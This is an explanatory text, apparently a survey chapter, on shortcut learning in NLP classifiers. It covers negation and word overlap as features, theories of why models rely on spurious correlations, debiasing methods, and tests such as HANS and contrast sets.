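Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain how negation can be both a shortcut and a feature a model needs. They use two quantities from the theory of causation. Let $x_i$ be the feature, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text, and $Y(X_i = x_i)$ the label the example would have if we set the feature to $x_i$.

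The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that replacing the feature would change the label:

$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label:

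$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big)$$

A feature's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that, taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every feature in language spurious, so in practice they treat spuriousness as a matter of degree.

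Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and ask how "no" and a final "!!" relate to the contradiction label.

| Hypothesis | Edit | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no animals outdoors | Replace "no" with "some" | Contradiction | Entailment |
| There are animals outdoors | Add "no" | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick | Replace "some" with "no" | Neutral | Neutral |
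| Any of these | Add or remove "!!" | Any | Unchanged |

Removing "no" from the only example that has both the word and the contradiction label changes the label, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. Adding "no" to the two other examples turns one of them into a contradiction, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.5. For "!!", both are 0. Joshi and colleagues call features like "!!" irrelevant, and exclamation marks in most film reviews would be irrelevant too. Negation is necessary but not sufficient, so a model needs both negation and other information to find the right label.

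These are averages, and individual cases can differ. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!", the label is contradiction with or without "not". To estimate PN on real data, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labeled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but the gap between punctuation and the other two features is large.

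A weakness of PS is that its definition considers only examples that lack the label. For negative sentiment, it measures how often adding "not" turns a positive sentence negative. It leaves out cases like "The pizza was not awful", where "not" fails to make the sentence negative. In Eisenstein's grammar, negating any positive sentence that has a plain verb makes it negative, so PS is 1 and the negated verb counts as not spurious at all, even though it doesn't determine the label. The idea of a feature that matters but needs context is sound, but this formula does not always capture it.

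PN also depends on what replaces the feature. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues change one word of the hypothesis at a time. "The teacher paid the doctor" is no longer entailed, but "An actor paid the doctor" still is. They conclude that word overlap has high PN, because a random replacement is seldom a synonym and so usually breaks the entailment. But replacing "actor" with "teacher" changes the hypothesis's meaning as well as its word overlap with the premise. A careful paraphrase could remove nearly all the overlap and still be entailed.

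This probably explains why researchers still disagree about NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call word overlap and negation logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. They had a language model remove such patterns from NLI pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When the edits removed negation words from hypotheses, the probability BERT assigned to contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Rewording a sentence can remove a negation word and keep its meaning, whereas Joshi and colleagues' random replacements usually remove the meaning too. A model should therefore ignore the choice of words and respond to the meaning.

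### How debiasing affects each kind

A developer can balance a dataset by dropping training examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. For an irrelevant feature, this removes a correlation that exists only because data collection was biased. Negation is different because it can affect the label and may correlate with it even in clean data. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing can still help with negation because it gives more influence to rare combinations, such as double negation in a positive review, which the model would otherwise learn poorly.

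They tested this on MultiNLI with RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model similar to BERT. For the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to some hypotheses. For the other kind of feature, they used word overlap, comparing pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise with pairs in which fewer than 20% do. They balanced the labels within each group, then trained on one group and tested on the other. Accuracy hardly depended on "!!", but models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. This may be because low-overlap entailments can require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, when a high-overlap one may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week".

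The researchers inserted "!!" themselves, so pairs with and without it need not differ in any other way, whereas pairs with high and low overlap differ in many ways. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, would have been a fairer comparison with overlap.

They also tried to delete the features from the model's internal representations. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear classifier to detect a feature, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer detect the feature. Removing "!!" made little difference to NLI accuracy. By the time the method had largely removed word overlap, after around 300 rounds, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments had dropped sharply, while average accuracy over all examples had fallen less. When they removed negation, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly.

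A successfully debiased model may well keep a shortcut feature if deleting it does damage. Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that a shortcut feature can be easier to read out of some debiased models than out of ordinary ones. Joshi and colleagues explain this through composite features. A model that has learned what "not good" means must represent the combination, and anyone who can read out the combination can also read out "not".

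To check this, they measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature from models trained in different ways. Higher compression scores below mean easier recovery.

| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the labels | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
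| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

(Product of experts and debiased focal loss give less weight to examples that the shortcut alone would solve. Group DRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss.)

No debiasing method made negation or word overlap harder to recover, and most made them slightly easier. Subsampling and group DRO largely hid "!!", product of experts barely did, and debiased focal loss did not, so the claim that debiasing hides irrelevant features holds for only some methods. The result was clearer in a synthetic task, where a symbol that helped determine the label stayed easy to recover even after the researchers removed its correlation with the label. An irrelevant symbol became harder to recover as the correlation weakened. Finding a feature inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model misuses it.

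Necessary features also complicate testing. Swapping a director's name should not change the prediction, so any change is an error. But replacing "not" with "also" often should change it, so testers must instead keep the feature fixed and vary the rest of the text, which introduces new difficulties. RoBERTa-large correctly labeled 93.6% of high-overlap non-entailments from MultiNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS includes constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors".

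### When to demand invariance

A developer can reasonably require that changing an irrelevant feature never changes the model's prediction. But applying the same requirement to negation would force the model to give "The pizza was amazing" and "The pizza wasn't amazing" the same label. A later section covers training methods that impose this requirement for irrelevant features.

Ravuru and Srivastava erased shortcut features from BERT with LEACE, a one-step linear method. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 65.4%, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points when they erased patterns of word overlap, negation and length. The damage depends on the model, as BERT lost more than 17 points on SNLI while the NLI-trained RoBERTa lost only about two. The features they erased for CivilComments also included insults such as "idiot", which are relevant to toxicity, so the gain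 didn't come only from removing irrelevant features.

Identity terms belong partly to both categories. "Women can't write books worth reading" is still insulting if "men" replaces "women", but harmless if "robots" does. The comment is toxic partly because it is about a group of people, though which group usually matters much less. A developer can therefore require the same score when one identity replaces another, but should let the model use the fact that the comment is about people.

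## Why do models learn shortcuts instead of the intended task?

Sometimes a shortcut helps a model predict the label because the core features leave some labels uncertain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying less on the spurious feature can mean a higher loss on in-distribution test data.

But models also learn shortcuts when the core features alone are enough to label every training example correctly, which is harder to explain.

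### Training with a 90% shortcut

Call the two labels +1 and −1, and let the model compute a score *f(x)* whose sign is its prediction. The margin *m* = *y f(x)* is positive if the prediction is correct. The logistic loss (also called cross-entropy) and the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct label are

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = 1 - p$$

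Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the average loss. In the last formula, the strength of each example's pull on the model equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. When the model's confidence in the correct label rises from 50% to 99%, the example's pull falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, while a core feature always agrees. Before training, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5. Later in training, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 where the shortcut agrees and 0.05 where it doesn't.

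| | Pull of the 90% that agree | Pull of the 10% that disagree | Net pull toward the shortcut | Pull toward the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | −0.05 | 0.14 |

At the start of training, the examples that agree with the shortcut pull on its weight nine times as hard as the exceptions do. Later, when the model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.95, the exceptions supply 68% of the total pull although they are a tenth of the data, and the shortcut's weight starts to shrink. If the shortcut were the only feature, the two pulls would cancel at a probability of 0.9, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, so 0.95 is slightly too high.

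Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured such gradients in small transformers. The models had to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and in 90% of the training examples the largest number alone gave the right answer. The simplest one-layer models never got past this shortcut. At the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples, close to the 9 to 1 that the cancellation point predicts per example. (Some two-layer models did learn the real rule, and imbalance seemed to help them, which a later section takes up.)

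The late reversal may not solve the problem, because the pull toward the core feature has dropped from 0.50 to 0.14 by then. The exceptions also pull the model toward anything else that would help predict their labels, including accidental details of individual texts, so the model can memorize the exceptions without learning the task.

### How slowly the shortcut fades

Even if a model learns the core feature, a shortcut it learned early can persist for a long time. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls the cause a statistical skew, meaning that the examples that agree with the shortcut outnumber the others.

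Take a linear model with weight $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the shortcut, both of which have the values +1 and −1. It's easiest to use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which is almost the same as the logistic loss when margins are large. The pulls on $w_s$ cancel when

$$0.9\, e^{-(w_c + w_s)} = 0.1\, e^{-(w_c - w_s)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$$

The shortcut's weight stays near 1.10, while $w_c$ keeps growing at an ever slower rate, roughly as the logarithm of training time *t*. The ratio $w_s/w_c$ is about 0.17 at *t* = 1,000 and 0.08 at *t* = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much training only halves the shortcut's relative weight. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general bound. If the shortcut agrees with the label with probability *p*, its relative contribution is at most of the order of

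$$\frac{\ln \frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

In the simple example, the remaining weight causes no errors by itself, because the model labels all examples correctly as long as $w_c$ exceeds $w_s$. But it can cause errors if the shortcut is stronger in the test data.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. The duplicates contained no new images, but networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the added feature than networks trained on the balanced set. For text, Du and colleagues report in their survey that longer fine-tuning can improve out-of-distribution accuracy considerably, which is at least consistent with a shortcut that fades slowly.

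When both features are on the same scale, the core feature has the stronger initial pull, 0.50 to the shortcut's 0.40. If the shortcut instead has the values +10 and −10, it predicts the label no better, but the pull on its weight is ten times as large and each unit of weight changes the score ten times as much. Its contribution to the score therefore grows at an initial rate of 40, compared with 0.50 for the core feature.

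### Features that are easy to extract

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated synthetic data with a core feature that gives the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that is no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging its values. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions.

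Neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so even the statistically optimal classifier may rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the shortcut than that classifier does. When the two features were equally predictive, neural networks preferred the more available one. They still relied too much on the shortcut when it was only 85% predictive but 64 times as large as the other feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while linear models showed little of it.

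A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the direction of the preference as

$$\operatorname{sign}\big[(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\big]$$

where *a* is a feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. A positive sign means a bias toward the more available feature. If one feature has twice the scale of another that is 90% predictive, the formula favors the larger one as long as it is more than about 74% predictive. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two features differ only in the ninth derivative of its measure of sensitivity, so it says little about how large the bias is.

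Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. A bird classifier did better on birds against a misleading background when the researchers shrank the background or removed its color. They did not test text. The two properties may also not be fully distinct, since in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

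*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when the decision boundary that best uses it has fewer straight pieces. A feature whose positive values all belong to one label and whose negative values all belong to the other needs only one piece, while a feature whose labels alternate across five bands of values needs four.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" trained networks on synthetic data in which every feature perfectly predicted the label. One feature was simple, with a single threshold separating the two classes. The others were complex, with the classes alternating across five bands. The networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect on their predictions, even when there were 249 of them. When the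 simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the complex ones. Similarly, when each image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck, the networks used the digit and ignored the photo.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) predicted it for all of them. The networks still did not use the complex features and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions.

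Shah and colleagues prove that such a bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer, for one kind of synthetic data. They hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple features. This seems plausible for NLI, where a model can detect "never" in one sentence but has to compare two sentences to find a contradiction. However, the hypothesis is hard to test without a way to count the pieces of a boundary in real text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias were limited to partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

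### Why the exceptions do not correct the model

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why models fail to learn the better feature later. They also show that models can rely on a shortcut even when both features are equally simple.

In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. The first number was a shortcut, either +10 or −10, whose sign agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. The second was a core feature that always equaled the label, and the other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model had 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy. A model that used only the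 second number would have scored 100% on both.

When several solutions fit the training data perfectly, whether a model learns a shortcut depends on which one gradient descent approaches. Once a linear model labels all training examples correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the logistic loss by making the weights larger. As the weights grow, the model's predictions approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

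Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, and the square of 0.1 is just 0.01. The max-margin classifier can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and fit the exceptions with noise. For instance, its weights on the noise can be a scaled sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. With *d* noise values per example, the benefit to each exception grows in proportion to *d*, while the disturbance to other examples grows only as √*d*. New examples have different noise, so this fit doesn't help classify them.

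Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are few enough exceptions to the shortcut, and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise values are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

A feature's scale matters in Puli and colleagues' experiment because many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear models were nearly unbiased. In their data, neither feature was always right and there was no separate noise to memorize, so a linear model could not label every training example correctly. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature doesn't change its predictions.

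Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related effect, called geometric skew, that does not need a large-scale shortcut. In image data, they observed that the weights needed to separate the classes by core features grow with the number of training examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. Classifying only the few examples where the shortcut fails therefore takes smaller weights than classifying the whole dataset by core features. A model can thus keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core features for the exceptions.

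If *q* is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all examples, the max-margin classifier's weight on the shortcut satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{q} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

For *q* = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. As *q* approaches 1, the upper limit falls to 0. Copying the exceptions until they are as common as the other examples would remove a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because copies don't change which weights fit the data. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their account mainly on images.

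Puli and colleagues conclude that training should favor equal margins over large ones. They tried several losses that stop rewarding a larger margin beyond some point, for example by adding a penalty proportional to *f(x)*² to the logistic loss. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%. When they chose the settings without group labels, it rose from 60.7% to between 65.6% and 67.8%.

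This is evidence from real text that the loss matters, but it only weakly supports the explanation. The theory assumes that a core feature determines every label, whereas raters often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. The new losses also had separate settings for each class because toxic comments are rare, and these settings may account for part of the gain.

### Larger models and memorization

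If memorization lets a model keep a shortcut, a model with more capacity to memorize might rely on the shortcut more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using two image datasets and synthetic data. They varied the size of the model and gave more weight to examples from small groups, so that each group counted equally in the loss.

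In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, hair color correlates with gender. The smallest model misclassified 25.6% of the group with the highest error, while models large enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60%. In Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, the highest group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best very large model. Average error fell as models got larger in both datasets.

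Sagawa and colleagues suggest that very large models tend toward solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose the core feature gives the wrong answer for 160 of 1,000 training examples, while the shortcut is wrong for 100. A model that relies on the shortcut has 60 fewer examples to memorize. If the shortcut were wrong for 300 examples, relying on the core feature would require less memorization. Their synthetic experiments fit this account. Large models did worse on the smallest groups when exceptions to the shortcut were rare and the shortcut was less noisy than the core feature, but better when the groups were equally large.

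Without the extra weight on small groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The result therefore casts doubt on whether reweighting works in large models, but it doesn't suggest that small models avoid shortcuts in ordinary training. In text, the survey by Du and colleagues reports the opposite trend, with larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa losing less accuracy out of distribution than smaller ones. Pretraining may explain the difference, as a later section discusses. Still, the BERT model that fitted nearly all of MultiNLI's worst group in training but did poorly on it in testing seems to have memorized the training examples.

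The explanations differ in what they require:

| Explanation | What favors the shortcut | Must the core feature be imperfect? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | A simpler decision boundary | No | Synthetic data, images |
| Availability | Larger or more direct signals | No, but it was in the synthetic tests | Synthetic data, images |
| Statistical skew | More examples that agree with it | No | Linear theory, images |
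| Geometric skew | Exceptions that take small weights to fit | No | Linear theory, images |
| Max-margin preference | Large scale, plus noise that can fit the exceptions | No | Synthetic data, images, CivilComments |
| Model size | Fewer examples to memorize | Yes, in the theory | Synthetic data, images |

Several of them can be true of the same model, and only one row includes an experiment on text.

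### Evidence from text

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for simple, early-learned features in models trained on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for judging whether evidence supports a claim. They ranked the words for each label by local mutual information (LMI):

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y) \cdot \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

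The logarithm is the PMI from the section on sampling and annotation. Multiplying it by the joint frequency of word and label gives more weight to common words. In the invented NLI data, the negation word has a PMI of 0.74 for contradiction and an LMI of 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.15. A word that occurs in only two of the 1,000 pairs, both contradictions, has a higher PMI of 1 but an LMI of 0.002.

The words form a long-tailed distribution when sorted by LMI, with a few high values and many near zero. The head consists mostly of function words, negation words, numbers and punctuation. Words that carry more of the meaning tend to be in the tail.

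Du and colleagues then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to BERT's predictions. The method starts from a blank input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how strongly each word affects the prediction along the way. In 25.3% of the MultiNLI training examples, the word that contributed most was in the top 5% of the LMI ranking. In 66.0% of the examples, at least one of the three words that contributed most was in the top 5%, compared with 31.4% for FEVER.

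These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen word would be in the top 5%, since function words and punctuation make up much of any English sentence. A clearer sign of shortcuts is that the most important word was in the hypothesis for 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. But the method measured only the layers after BERT's encoder, which has already mixed information from the two sentences.

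Du and colleagues estimated how much a model relies on shortcuts for a particular example by adding two scores. The first is 1 if either of the example's two most important words is in the top 5% by LMI, and 0 otherwise. The second compares the final model with the model after one pass through the training data. It is the cosine similarity of their word-importance scores if both predict the same label, and 0 otherwise. The sum, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the example's shortcut degree *b*.

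When BERT was trained first on the half of MultiNLI with the higher shortcut degree, validation accuracy rose quickly, and training on the other half then lowered it. This was taken as evidence that models learn shortcut examples first. The argument is partly circular, because the shortcut degree includes a score that is high for examples the model already treats after one pass as it will at the end of training. BERT's encoder was also kept fixed during that first pass, which limited what the model could learn early on.

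Their remedy, LTGR, makes a model less confident on examples with a high shortcut degree. An ordinary model first produces a probability $\sigma_j$ for each label *j*. LTGR flattens these probabilities:

$$s_j = \frac{\sigma_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k \sigma_k^{\,1-b}}$$

A new model then learns from a mixture of the flattened probabilities (80%) and the true labels (20%). For example, a shortcut degree of 0.5 would flatten the first model's probabilities from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. A degree of 1 would make all three equal, and a degree of 0 would leave them unchanged.

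The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. "Hard" is the part of MultiNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, and FEVER Symmetric pairs the same suspicious words with both supported and refuted claims.

| Training method | MultiNLI | Hard | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 75.4 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
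| LTGR | 84.4 | 77.1 | 58.0 | 85.5 | 57.9 |
| LTGR with shuffled shortcut degrees | 84.2 | 73.7 | 55.3 | – | – |
| Product of experts | 82.2 | 77.1 | 58.6 | 82.4 | 58.1 |

LTGR improved accuracy on all three difficult test sets without lowering it on the ordinary ones. Product of experts did slightly better on HANS and FEVER Symmetric but lost two to three points on the ordinary ones. LTGR's gains are modest, and assigning the shortcut degrees to the wrong examples still produced about half of the improvement on HANS, so some of that gain must come from lowering the model's confidence in general. On the hard MultiNLI pairs, shuffling the degrees made the model worse than ordinary training did, so the correct degrees mattered there.

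In a further test, Du and colleagues created a shortcut by putting an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the modified data. When they added the mark to every hypothesis in the hard test set, the model labeled every pair as an entailment. The mark had almost never appeared with another label in training, so there were almost no examples that could reduce the weight the model gave it. Training with LTGR raised accuracy from zero to 30.5% on contradictions and 17.5% on neutral pairs.

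## How can one tell whether a trained model relies on a shortcut?

PMI and *z* measure correlations in a dataset, not whether a model uses them. The same goes for the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when a feature is present by the odds when it is absent:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{n(\text{feature},\, y)\,/\,n(\text{feature},\, \text{not } y)}{n(\text{no feature},\, y)\,/\,n(\text{no feature},\, \text{not } y)}$$

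An odds ratio of 1 means no association. In the invented NLI data, the odds ratio of negation and contradiction is (200/40)/(300/460) = 7.7. This value is the same whether or not a model trained on those data relies on the shortcut, so one has to test the model to find out.

### Hiding part of the input

Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only test on two datasets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of the ten, their hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gap was widest where workers had written the hypotheses, as in SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%). But on SPR, which researchers had generated from templates, the model reached 86.6%, more than the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%).

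A model that sees only the hypothesis can score well without relying on artifacts. For example, SciTail, a dataset based on school science questions, includes the hypothesis that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which a model might label as entailed simply because it is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge can be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it is not what NLI is meant to test. A dataset may also contain shortcuts even if the model scores poorly, because a model that sees only one sentence can't exploit relations between the two, such as word overlap.

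The larger problem is that the hypothesis-only model differs from the model people want to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a student who never sees the premises and so has to rely on give-aways. A student with the full material may still learn the task properly.

To test for shortcuts, researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI with and without premises (91% and 70% accuracy). They then picked test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. A model that ignored the premise would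 give the same answer both times.

The full RoBERTa model was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, so it used the premise. The bag-of-words model was right on 16%. In Srikanth and Rudinger's results, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, although they write that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, and the new premise supported that detail. One would expect these errors if the wording of the hypothesis still pulled the model toward "neutral".

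Some of the errors probably reflect doubtful labels. A second person, who labeled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, agreed on roughly 85% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78). Compared with that, 73% accuracy is decent, but the model may still rely somewhat on the hypothesis, since a model can use the premise and also rely on artifacts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test with more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on part of them, depending on the task and the data.

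### Examples on which the shortcut fails

If one suspects a particular shortcut, a more direct test is to collect examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests three heuristics that all lead to the answer "entailment". The last three columns show accuracy in percent on pairs where the heuristic is wrong. The 2026 figures come from a rerun by Ravuru and Srivastava.

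| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Pair it gets wrong | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2026 | RoBERTa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 16 | 10 | 81 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 16 | 5 | 41 |

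Models are likely to learn the heuristics because they usually give the right answer. MultiNLI has 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate the 30,000 pairs in HANS, half of which support the heuristics and half of which contradict them. BERT scored between 95% and 99% where "entailment" was the correct answer. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50% overall, so BERT's 52.2% in the previous section's table means that it gave that answer almost every time.

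A low score could also mean that the sentences are too difficult. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and got 76% right, while three linguists got 97%. But the workers did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, and BERT did not. BERT also seems to know the relevant grammar. Earlier studies had found that it performs well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the two, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

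When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100%. This shows the model could learn the distinctions, though it may partly have learned the templates. In one variant, they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypothesis and kept those that don't. BERT then got every omitted pair wrong, probably because the extra data had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

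The results for RoBERTa show that a finding about one model is weak evidence about another. RoBERTa was trained on the same MultiNLI data as BERT and mostly avoids the lexical overlap heuristic, but it still fails on most of the subsequence pairs. Results can also differ between training runs of the same model. BERT's 10% on lexical overlap in 2026 is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of almost ten points.

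HANS covers only heuristics that somebody thought of in advance, and its sentences are not much like those in MultiNLI. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test examples instead. People who know the dataset well make small changes to an example, usually ones that change the correct label. In a film review, "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" becomes "it creates a deep connection". Most of the text stays the same, including any artifacts in it. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. A model is consistent on that set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

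| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Numerical questions (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The researchers also tested themselves on sets they had not written. They scored 93.9% on edited film reviews and 94.3% on the originals, so the edits had not just made the reviews harder.

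In the IMDb data, each review has one edited copy with the opposite label, so a model that gets exactly one of the two right must have given both the same label. BERT erred on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the copies, which add up to 22.0%, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. If its accuracy on the originals of these pairs was typical, it almost never got both versions wrong, and nearly all of its failures were cases in which the sentiment changed but its answer did not.

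Failing a contrast set doesn't show which feature the model relied on, because the set isn't designed to test for a particular one. Gardner and colleagues also stress that passing proves little. Nobody can write every possible edit, so a model may be right on all the edits in the set and wrong on others.

### Scoring the words

Attribution methods such as integrated gradients score each word's contribution to a prediction. They can reveal possible shortcuts that no one had thought of, such as a punctuation mark with a high score in many texts. It is harder to tell from a word's score whether the model misuses that word.

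Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are no animals outdoors", a model that compares the sentences depends on "no" to find the contradiction, and so does a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "no". Any sensible method for scoring the importance of words would give "no" a high score in both models. Telling them apart requires a test example like those in HANS. With the hypothesis "There are no cats in the sky", for example, only the second model has to answer "contradiction".

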